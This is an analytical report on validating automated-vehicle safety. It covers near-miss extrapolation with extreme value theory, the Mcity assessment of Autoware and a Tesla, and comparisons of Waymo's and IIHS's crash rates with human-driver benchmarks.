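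This estimate depends heavily on ξ. The table keeps σ at 0.25 and changes only ξ:

| ξ | Expected encounters below 1 s | Expected encounters below 0.5 s | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 24 | 2.3 | 16 |
| −0.10 | 21 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| −0.15 | 19 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

A tester who observed 21 encounters below one second could not tell which of the three curves was right, although the crash rates they predict differ by a factor of about 3,700. If ξ is below about −0.17, the curve ends before it reaches contact, so the method predicts that the vehicle will never crash. The tester should report both the best estimate and the range of crash rates that fit the data.

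The method also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss, with the same causes. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on which near-miss measure is used. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rates the threats to the method's validity from minor to serious.

Åsljung found in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that estimates were more robust when they used a measure of how close a vehicle came to the point where a collision was unavoidable, rather than how close it came to contact. One such measure is the brake threat number, the required deceleration divided by the hardest braking available. If this number is above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

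### Predicted and recorded crashes

*Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* reports an early test of the method on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. Researchers recorded eight hours of traffic at each junction. Their estimates fell within the 95 per cent intervals from the crash records at seven of the 12 junctions. A simulation suggested that matching the precision of four years of crash counts would take three to six weeks of observation.

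In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung estimated collision frequency from a field test of 250,000 kilometres and judged the estimates "reasonable" when compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. At three crashes per million miles, the rate for Michigan drivers quoted earlier, a test of that length would be expected to include about half a crash, so the check had to rely on general crash statistics rather than crashes in the test.

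Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, give both predictions and crash records for five junctions in Leeds. They used simulated conflicts. A neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic drove the cars, and the researchers simulated an hour of morning traffic five times at each junction. They fitted the curve in two ways: to each hour separately, averaging the five predictions, and to all five hours together. The table gives crashes per year, except for the recorded total:

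| Junction | Recorded crashes, 2021–2023 | Recorded rate and 95% interval | Predicted, hours fitted separately | Predicted, hours fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.0 (0.21 to 2.92) | About 1 | About 1 |
| B | 3 | 1.0 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| C | 2 | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| D | 8 | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| E | 1 | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

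All five predictions in the first set fall within the intervals, as do three of the five in the second. But the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also fall within all of them.

The published formula also scales the crash probability up from the simulated hours to a year without including the number of conflicts past the threshold, which is part of step 5 above. At junction D, the published values for the combined hours give a crash probability of about 0.35 per cent per conflict. At that rate, even one conflict in the five simulated hours would mean about six crashes a year, more than the 2.11 in the table. The researchers must have fitted the curve to many more conflicts, so the full calculation would predict far more crashes. They also scaled morning rush-hour traffic up to every hour of the year. The agreement with the crash records is therefore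 weak evidence that the method can predict the number of crashes.

Simulated drivers can produce realistic near misses and still crash far too often or not at all. When the study's researchers counted simulated crashes directly instead of extrapolating from conflicts, they got no crashes at three junctions, 1,752 a year at the fourth and 47,304 a year at the fifth. The network had learned from traffic with very few crashes.

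Predictions of crash severity are harder to validate, because there are even fewer crashes at each level of severity. The Leeds junctions had only 17 crashes in three years, too few for Liu, Prato and Markkula to separate severe crashes from minor ones. Measures such as Extended Delta-V take into account the likely force of an impact, but this alone doesn't show that they predict how many people will be injured.

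### Whether the link holds for automated vehicles

A link between near misses and crashes that is well validated for human drivers might not hold for automated vehicles, because the same near miss can carry a different risk. In the earlier example of a vehicle closing on a stationary car at 10 m/s on dry asphalt, a system that reacts in half a second needs a time to collision of at least 1.1 seconds to stop. A surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs at least 2.1 seconds. At a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, the system could therefore stop in time but the driver could not. Testers who applied the ratio of crashes to conflicts for human drivers would overestimate this system's crash rate.

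A perception failure can have the opposite effect. Suppose a vehicle detects 9,999 out of 10,000 pedestrians and brakes gently for all of them, without coming close to any. It fails to detect the remaining pedestrian and hits them without braking. A curve fitted to the other encounters would predict almost no crashes. Crashes of this kind have a different cause from the recorded encounters, so the main assumption of extreme value theory does not hold.

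Collisions with fixed objects may also happen without a series of near misses beforehand. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Waymo recalled 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after minor collisions with barriers such as gates and chains. A car that does not recognise a chain across a driveway as an obstacle will probably hit the first one in its path.

If the car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to clear its path in time, the recording shows a close pass in which the car did not respond. Testers should look at every such run, because the pedestrian may have prevented the crash. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes an approach from the safety standard ISO 21448 that testers can also use to estimate the risk from missed detections separately. They multiply how often the vehicle meets an object, which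 they can estimate from road data, by the probability that it detects the object too late or not at all, which they can estimate from perception tests.

The best evidence would come from comparing an automated fleet's near misses with its own later crashes, but no published study appears to have done this. One reason is that most reporting rules cover only crashes with injury or damage, as *SAVeD* (2025) notes, so the companies hold most of the near-miss data.

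The closest studies do not compare near-miss predictions with actual crashes. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) estimates how dangerous different streets are by applying extreme value theory to sensor recordings from Waymo's cars. The researchers checked the model's predictions against near misses they had left out of the fitting. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones. If it continues to overpredict as severity increases to the point of collision, its crash estimates will also be too high.

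*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) uses the brake threat number and field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. These intervals can show the uncertainty from limited data but cannot allow for a type of failure missing from the data.

One forecast can be roughly compared with fleet results. Alozi and Hussein (2022), in *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions*, used conflicts between automated vehicles and pedestrians to predict 2.3 to 3.7 collisions per million kilometres. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would have produced about 1,000 to 1,600 collisions with pedestrians. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies only about three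 such crashes, including any that didn't involve pedestrians. Of 1,000 or more collisions with pedestrians, more than three would almost certainly have caused serious injuries. The forecast therefore looks far too high for this fleet, but it was based on older vehicles, so the gap could reflect better driving as well as a faulty method.

### Driving for the score

A developer who tunes a vehicle to a near-miss measure could make it so cautious that other drivers run into it. If the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s with another car 12 metres behind at the same speed, it might brake to a stop at 6 m/s² for a shadow. If the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the cars collide at 6 m/s. The vehicle's time to collision with objects ahead would show no danger at any point.

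Early automated vehicles had crashes that fit this pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of California test reports up to March 2017, in which most crashes involved another driver rear-ending the automated vehicle, usually at or near zero speed. This doesn't prove that timid driving caused the crashes, since drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reason.

A tester can make this tactic much less rewarding by also measuring time to collision for the car behind and by counting unnecessary braking against the vehicle in the trivial cases.

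Minimum time to collision can also understate the safety of a system that brakes late but reliably. If a vehicle always waits until it needs to brake at 6 m/s², then stops just in time, its minimum time to collision will be poor in every run, even if it never crashes. Measuring its distance from the point where a collision becomes unavoidable is fairer, because this takes its braking ability into account. Repeated runs can also test its reliability directly.

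Although this vehicle is reliable on a dry track, it could still crash on a wet road. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it starts braking 8.3 metres from the obstacle. On the wet asphalt used in earlier examples, where it can brake at only 4.9 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 4.3 m/s. Its poor score correctly shows that it leaves little room for worse conditions. The tester should repeat the case on a wet road before deciding that late braking is harmless.

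### Disengagements and hard braking

A disengagement occurs when an automated vehicle's system switches off or its test driver takes over. From 2014, California required companies to file yearly reports of disengagements during testing, and journalists often used the miles between disengagements to rank companies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says the reports are not designed for such comparisons.

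The number of disengagements depends on the driver as well as the vehicle. If one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and another tells them to wait until a crash is likely, the first will report more disengagements even with identical software. Companies can also lower their counts by testing on easier roads. And nobody knows how many takeovers prevented a crash, because nobody can see what would have happened without them.

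New rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 drop the disengagement reporting requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because it included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a malfunction or loss of performance which stops the system from driving reliably.

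The department also planned for the new rules to require reports of hard braking during testing. An event counts if the vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. This criterion is more objective than a driver's decision to take over. But the speed limit condition excludes many of the city streets where vehicles meet pedestrians, and a developer could avoid a report by limiting braking to 4.9 m/s², even when harder braking would be safer.

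A hard-braking count also mixes good and bad driving. A vehicle may brake hard because a child runs out, which is good driving, or because it detected a queue too late, which is not. A vehicle that fails to detect the child and drives past doesn't add to the count. Li, Shahane and colleagues showed that hard braking is more common on dangerous roads, but not that vehicles which brake hard more often are more dangerous. Hard braking is more informative when the tester also knows what caused it and how much braking the situation required.

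### Uses that the evidence supports

Near-miss measures are most useful for comparing versions of one vehicle in the same test cases. If a software update reduces the minimum time to collision in a cut-in from 1.8 to 0.9 seconds over repeated runs, the developer should find out why, even if the vehicle never crashes. Comparisons between different makes are less reliable, because the vehicles may react and brake differently. A tester can give more weight to a large difference that appears in several measures than to a small difference in one.

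Near-miss measures can also help a tester choose which recordings to examine and which test cases to repeat. A false alarm here wastes only some time, so the tester can set a loose limit that flags more encounters and watch the closest ones.

Companies could use near-miss measures to monitor vehicles already in service. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) proposes a monitor that estimates a fleet's crash rate from its near misses. In a simulated example, the monitor greatly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe system, compared with waiting for crashes to accumulate. A high estimate can justify restricting or withdrawing a vehicle early, because a false alarm would cost money but would not cause deaths. A low estimate is a much weaker reason to approve a vehicle, because the failures that will cause its crashes may not appear among the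 near misses.

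## A complete assessment worked through: Autoware and a Tesla at the Mcity test site

Liu and colleagues carried out most of the steps described so far in a single assessment at Mcity, using two tests. Their competency test, like a driving exam, presents the vehicle with one staged encounter at a time. Their traffic test measures the vehicle's crash rate as it drives laps among simulated human drivers. They ran Autoware through both tests in a computer model of Mcity. On the real track, they then ran a short version of the competency test with a Tesla and a short version of the traffic test with a Lincoln running Autoware.

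### Setting up the competency test

Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills, which they call behavioural competencies, for daytime driving on city streets in fair weather. Examples include responding to a cut-in and turning right into traffic. They wrote 33 to 99 test cases for each competency, 783 in all. Each case had three runs, and a single collision in any of them was enough to fail the competency.

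In the cut-in cases, Autoware set its own speed (8.3 m/s on the empty road), so the testers could vary only the gap and the closing speed. Liu and colleagues explain in their methodology that the other car followed a script, so Autoware had to prevent the crash alone. On their scale of required braking, a low-risk cut-in needs up to 1.96 m/s², a medium-risk one up to 4.41 m/s² and a high-risk one up to 7.06 m/s², which is close to the braking limit on a dry road.

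The researchers used different scales for other competencies. A car turning across traffic can avoid a crash by braking or by accelerating, so they calculated both. When an oncoming car drifts into the lane, braking alone may not prevent a crash, so they graded those cases by the time available to change lanes.

### Six passes and eight failures

Autoware passed six of the 14 competencies. The last column gives the results from an earlier version of the study, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2025.

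| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result | Result in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Following a car | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| A car in the next lane drifts over | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| An oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail | Fail |
| An oncoming car turns left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | Fail | Fail |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail | Pass |
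| A car turns right into the path | 72 | 2.8% | Fail | Fail |
| Turning right into traffic | 37 | 32.4% | Fail | Fail |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail | Fail |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail | Pass |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Fail | Fail |
| A stopped car partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
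| A traffic light turns yellow | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

Autoware also passed six competencies in May 2025, but four of the 14 results have changed since then. In the earlier version, 14 of 46 cut-in cases ended in a collision, and Autoware entered the roundabout safely in all 40 cases. The researchers changed the number of cases for some competencies, though not for entering the roundabout. Whatever caused the changes, the number of competencies passed is a poor summary of how well Autoware drives.

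Autoware did worst with pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. It was travelling at only 5 m/s (11 mph), and hard braking from that speed stops a car in less than 2 metres. The pedestrians it hit had started to cross when it was between 6.6 and 23.7 metres away. It avoided a collision in 21 of 99 runs, but in 15 of those it reached the crossing point before the pedestrian did. It gave way in the other six, all of which began with the pedestrian at least 25 metres ahead.

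At the crosswalk, Autoware braked within 1.5 seconds in all 150 runs and never hit the pedestrian. The researchers had bypassed its perception software, so perception errors cannot explain the difference. The May 2025 version attributes the difference to Autoware failing to recognise that a pedestrian intends to cross when there is no crosswalk.

When an oncoming car turned left across its path, Autoware collided in 165 of 297 runs. In 102 of these collisions, it kept going at 5 m/s after the other car began to turn, then either braked very gently about two seconds late or did not brake at all. In the other 63, the turn began when Autoware was no more than 1.3 metres from the point of conflict or had just passed it. Braking could not have prevented those crashes, and only accelerating away might have.

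The 71.2 per cent collision share for an oncoming car that drifts into the lane makes Autoware look safer than it was, because 24 of the 44 runs without a collision ended while the cars were still at least 9.8 metres apart. Of the 129 runs in which the cars met, 109 (84 per cent) ended in a collision. Autoware did not steer away in any of the 153 runs.

### What the near-miss measures add

Liu and colleagues also sorted the runs without a collision into five categories, from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative", using measures such as minimum time to collision, the clearance the car kept and post-encroachment time. They took some of the category boundaries from studies of human drivers and set others by engineering judgement.

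Autoware was too cautious in most runs of four of the six competencies it passed:

- **Cut-ins:** 81 per cent of runs were over-cautious.
- **Following a car:** the typical time headway at a steady speed was 8.5 seconds, compared with an upper limit of 2.2 seconds for normal driving.
- **Crosswalk:** after the pedestrian had crossed, Autoware waited too long in 71 per cent of runs.
- **Stopped car:** in 67 per cent of runs, Autoware stopped further away than normal, usually more than 5 metres from the other car.

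The crosswalk figure comes from the study's summary table. Elsewhere the researchers give 93 per cent, based on post-encroachment time alone. The difference appears to come from 37 runs that ended before Autoware entered the pedestrian's path. The numbers fit if the researchers counted these runs as normal in the table and as ultra-conservative in the 93 per cent calculation.

The stopped-car results have a similar problem. In 84 of 252 runs, Autoware drove past the obstruction without stopping, and the table puts all of these in the normal category. In three of them it passed within 25 centimetres of the other car.

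When a car drifted over from the next lane, 66 per cent of runs were ultra-conservative by minimum time to collision, but 51 per cent were aggressive by the gap that Autoware left. Autoware braked, but often not enough to stay behind the other car. In 31 of the 108 runs, the front of its vehicle drew level with the back of the other car, and only the sideways distance between them prevented a collision.

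A pass at the traffic light shows even less, because no other road user took part and only a collision counted as a failure. A car that drove through a red light would still have passed. Autoware made sensible decisions about whether to stop, but all 98 of its stops ended past the stop line, by up to 1.6 metres.

The near-miss data also suggest that the cut-in cases may have been easier than planned. At least 43 of the 108 runs were in the high-risk group, which should require braking at more than 4.41 m/s². Yet when the researchers calculated the required braking from the recorded runs, only two needed more than 2 m/s². In 98 runs, Autoware was already braking when the other car began to move sideways. It may have made many cases easier by slowing down beforehand, as Waymo's car did on the track. Autoware braked at about 2 m/s² in every run, so its clean record is weak evidence that it could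 handle a cut-in that needs twice as much braking.

Average braking can hide the cause of a crash. In the 36 collisions that occurred when Autoware turned right into traffic, its average braking was close to what the situation required. But it braked gently at first, at a median of 0.47 m/s² in the first half of the run, and reached its hardest braking only in the last 1.4 seconds.

### The traffic test

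On each lap, Autoware drove along a main road, through junctions with traffic lights, and through several roundabouts. The other cars started from random positions and reacted to Autoware. A lap ended when Autoware crashed or got back to the start.

After the researchers tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to crash records, those drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for drivers in Michigan. This agreement shows that the tuning worked, but it is not an independent check of how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

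For importance sampling, the researchers multiplied the probability of each dangerous event by 3,000, capping the result at 10 per cent at junctions and 1 per cent elsewhere, according to the May 2025 version.

After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware, or one every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulator, gives a different ratio for what appear to be the same runs. It also reports 936 hours of computing, but it counts about 6,000 laps and 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile. It uses a human crash rate of 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, which makes Autoware about 2,200 times as likely to crash per mile as a human driver. The different human rate accounts for more of the difference between the ratios than the different Autoware rate does.

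Part of the difference in laps may arise because the May 2025 version leaves out laps in which the simulation malfunctioned or Autoware got stuck. Excluding a lap is reasonable when the simulator is at fault, but a car that stops for no reason in a roundabout endangers others. The crash rate should therefore appear alongside the number of laps on which the car got stuck.

Autoware crashes so often that importance sampling was hardly necessary. In ordinary simulated traffic, Autoware would have about 96 crashes in 32,000 miles, enough to estimate its crash rate to within 20 per cent. Importance sampling matters much more for a vehicle that is nearly as safe as a human driver or safer, and the Mcity study did not use it to test such a vehicle.

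### Three faults found in traffic

The roundabout fault that Autoware's developers later corrected began when another car entering the roundabout edged slightly into Autoware's path. Autoware planned a new path around the car, moved over and got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, so a fixed set of test cases could easily have missed it.

Autoware also responded too late when it had the right of way and an aggressive driver approached from a side road or entered a roundabout without yielding. It did not react until the other car was in its path, which led to several crashes. The same problem had appeared in the competency test, where Autoware collided in 45.9 per cent of the runs in which another car entered the roundabout.

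At a junction, Autoware began a left turn on a green light and then stopped in the middle, blocking traffic. It was giving way to a car facing a red light on the crossing road. Autoware predicted that the car would drive straight through because its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account. The test confirmed a limitation that Autoware's manual already listed.

Sun and colleagues describe a crash that shows how excessive caution can be dangerous. Another car cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a complete stop. Once the way was clear, it pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Autoware had no collisions in the cut-in competency test, but that test included only the car cutting in, with no car behind Autoware.

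### A Tesla and a Lincoln on the real track

The Tesla Model 3 ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. Liu and colleagues tested it with the child dummy, which crossed away from a crosswalk, and with a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path. They chose five test cases for each encounter, with at least one at each level of risk. The Tesla passed all ten cases.

If the ten cases are treated as random, independent runs, the Tesla's crash probability could still be as high as about 26 per cent. Each encounter on its own had five passes, so its upper bound is 45 per cent. However, the cases were not random, because the researchers chose them partly to suit what the platforms could do.

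The Tesla's ten passes show that it handled these encounters much better than Autoware did in simulation. A vehicle that collided as often as Autoware did would pass five random runs of each encounter less than once in 100,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two vehicles drove at different speeds and faced different cases.

The Lincoln ran Autoware and was the only real car on the track; the others were simulated. The researchers again bypassed the perception software and sent Autoware the positions of the simulated cars. In one run, the Lincoln entered a junction on a green light while a simulated car ran the red light from the side. The Lincoln slowed but still "hit" it. Over multiple laps, the researchers observed several kinds of crash, as they had in the simulation, but did not estimate a crash rate. This part of the study shows that a laboratory can run the traffic test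 with a real car, but it adds little about how often Autoware crashes.

### How far to trust the results

The study gives strong evidence that the tested version of Autoware was not ready for public roads. Its estimated crash rate was so high that a twofold error in either rate would not change the conclusion. Real sensors would probably have made its performance worse by adding missed and late detections to its poor decisions.

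There is weaker evidence that an outside laboratory could use the whole method on a commercial vehicle. The researchers call it a black-box approach, and their Tesla test fits that description. But they had to connect to Autoware's software to bypass its perception, and a manufacturer might not allow that access. Nobody has yet used their traffic test to estimate the crash rate of a closed commercial system.

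The right-turn results add to the doubts about the 95 per cent confidence that Liu and colleagues attach to a passed competency. That confidence rests on their assumption about similar cases. In one case with a right-turning car, Autoware failed to brake and crashed in one run, but braked and avoided the car in the other two. The time to collision at the start was 1.25 seconds in the run with the crash and 1.26 to 1.28 seconds in the other two.

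Their use of larger neighbourhoods for easier cases is also doubtful. In tests with pedestrians away from a crosswalk, Autoware collided in 78 per cent of low-risk runs and 73 per cent of high-risk runs, so the braking a case required was a poor guide to whether Autoware would crash.

The rule that one collision means failure is stricter for competencies with more cases. A vehicle with a 1 per cent chance of crashing in each run would fail the 273-run left-turn test 94 per cent of the time, but would fail the 99-run test with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk only 63 per cent of the time. Seven collisions in 273 runs and 78 in 99 both count as failures, so the share of runs that end in a collision is more informative than the number of tests passed.

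The results do not apply to darkness or bad weather, and the competency test covered only low speeds even within the chosen domain. Autoware's normal speed was at most 8.3 m/s (19 mph), although the domain included roads with a 30 mph limit. With equally hard braking, a car's braking distance from 30 mph is about seven times that from 11 mph, the speed used in the pedestrian tests.

The tested software is also old. The roundabout fault is number 5687 on the developers' public list of problems, Autoware Foundation's *Issues*. Number 6940 on that list dates from 8 May 2024, so the researchers must have found the fault before then. The crash rate and the Tesla results appeared in the May 2025 version of the study. Liu and colleagues published their code and data with that version, including the customised copy of Autoware, so another laboratory could repeat the simulated tests and compare the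 old software with a current release.

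## Comparing crash rates on public roads with those of human drivers

Every test described so far depends on an assumption, for example that a dummy moves enough like a child, that simulated drivers make realistic mistakes, or that near misses correlate with crashes. A fleet's crash record on public roads doesn't depend on any of these. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) calls on-road performance the gold standard for judging a safety technology. All five authors work for Waymo, whose driverless taxis supply most of the usable data. However, the record is available only once the cars are in service, and comparing it with human driving requires a benchmark that has its own assumptions.

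### From crash reports to a rate ratio

A group of researchers from universities, developers, insurers and safety institutes published the RAVE checklist in 2025 (the letters stand for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). It requires the two sides of a comparison to match in the crashes they count, the driving they cover and the units they use. An analyst can meet these requirements in five steps:

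1. Define a crash, and decide whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles.
2. Align the reporting, so that both sides include equally minor crashes.
3. Match the roads and places.
4. Count the miles that each side drove there.
5. Divide crashes by miles on each side, divide the fleet's rate by the human rate, and calculate an interval for the ratio.

The choice of unit in step 1 causes many errors. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. An automated fleet's cars mostly collide with vehicles outside the fleet, so its record gives crashed vehicles per mile, and the human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, US police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would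 look about a third worse than human drivers by the first figure and a quarter better by the second.

### The US crash-reporting order

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, under a standing general order that it has amended three times. At first, companies had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

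NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold for reporting crashes, effective 16 June 2025. A company now has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must include any other crash in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

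Suppose a driver taps the back of a driverless taxi at a red light, causing $500 of damage and no injuries. The taxi's operator would have had to report this crash in May 2025 but not in July, so a fall in the total number of reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer driving.

The order does not require companies to report mileage, so its data alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, has asked NHTSA to require mileage reporting. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), explaining that the order serves as an early warning of defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give the public another chance to comment.

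### The IIHS comparison

In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study published in July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger aligned the reporting by reading the crash descriptions. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents away from public roads, incidents with a human driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris, which left 736 crashes.

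For each crash, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They accepted an answer if at least two of them agreed, and discussed the other crashes until all three did. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes.

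The result depends heavily on this step. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, and human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Ratio to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, however minor | 372 | 7.4 | 1.83 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

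Teoh and colleagues use the middle row. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's crash rate was between 60 and 75 per cent lower than the human rate. Without the alignment, Waymo's cars would appear to crash nearly twice as often as human drivers.

Their judgements are subjective, but only large errors would reverse the result. For Waymo to match the human rate, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be reportable, rather than 64. The coding is also consistent with police involvement, which is mentioned in the reports for 68 per cent of the "yes" crashes, 42 per cent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 per cent of the rest.

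The cities differ. The intervals in this table use the exact method for crash counts described earlier:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.63) |
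| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 (0.13 to 3.7) |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes, so the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

The modest difference in San Francisco may come partly from the human data. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) note in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that California's state database does not have to include police-reported crashes without injuries. Missing crashes would make human drivers look safer. In the IIHS data, 53 per cent of human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix, as would be expected if crashes without injuries were missing. The official estimate of human mileage around San Francisco also jumped by 29 per cent in 2024, which lowered the human crash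 rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in the state's reporting, but found that the jump made little difference to their overall result.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's most recent release covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported it in September. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on four outcomes:

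| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflates in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Over that distance, the benchmark drivers would have had 841 more crashes with an injury. The reduction in the last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so its interval runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo marks a possible serious crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time, so crashes may be added later, and even one or two would noticeably change the count.

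Austin looks different with more data. After 21 million miles there, Waymo's injury crash rate is 84 per cent below the benchmark.

Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the 2025 order is narrower. For example, it doesn't require a report if another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, causes less than $1,000 of damage and injures a passenger, who has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital. Waymo drove more than 100 million of its miles in 2026, under the new rules. It may report such crashes anyway, and there may be few of them, but any omission would make its injury rate look lower than it is.

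### Two benchmarks for one city

For crashes with an injury in San Francisco, IIHS gives a human rate of 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. Both leave out freeways, and both start from police records. The published descriptions allow a rough account of the difference:

| Cause | IIHS | Waymo | Approximate effect on Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
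| Unreported crashes | No correction | Assumes police miss 32% of injury crashes | × 1.47 |
| Years | 2022 to 2024 | 2023, if it matches Waymo's latest benchmark study | × 1.1 |
| Vehicles | All types | Passenger vehicles only | × 1.05 |
| Where the cars drive | No weighting | More weight to areas where Waymo drives most | × 1.3 |
| Area | The whole urban area, including Oakland | The counties where Waymo operates | × 2.4 |

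The first figure is 1 divided by 0.68, because Waymo assumes that police record 68 per cent of injury crashes. The figure for years compares the 2023 rate in the IIHS data, 1.39, with the average of 1.27. The figure for vehicles comes from national data. For the weighting, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite a study of one operator's move from early testing to a taxi service across San Francisco. Its cars then drove mostly in dense districts where the expected human crash rate was over 30 per cent above the county average. The last figure is what remains, so it also includes any error in the others.

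The two analyses also count Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo includes minor injuries that the order requires it to report, then raises the human rate to allow for crashes that people don't report. IIHS doesn't adjust the human rate, but removes Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. With this method, IIHS gets 0.31 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco, compared with 0.67 in Waymo's own figures, although the IIHS data also end 18 months earlier.

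Both methods give a large reduction, 75 per cent for IIHS and 90 per cent for Waymo. Comparing Waymo's rate with IIHS's benchmark would give 47 per cent, and comparing IIHS's rate with Waymo's benchmark would give 95 per cent. Neither mixed comparison is valid, because only one of the two rates would include minor crashes.

Waymo's weighting by district is sound, since a taxi that works downtown should be compared with human drivers downtown. Its correction for unreported crashes is less certain because it applies a national estimate to every city. Without that correction, Waymo's crash reduction for San Francisco would be 85 per cent instead of 90, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

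### What the totals hide

In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were struck from behind only 40 per cent less often than human-driven vehicles, and the interval for the ratio of those two rates, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

Waymo's newer figures show the same pattern for crashes with injuries:

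| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
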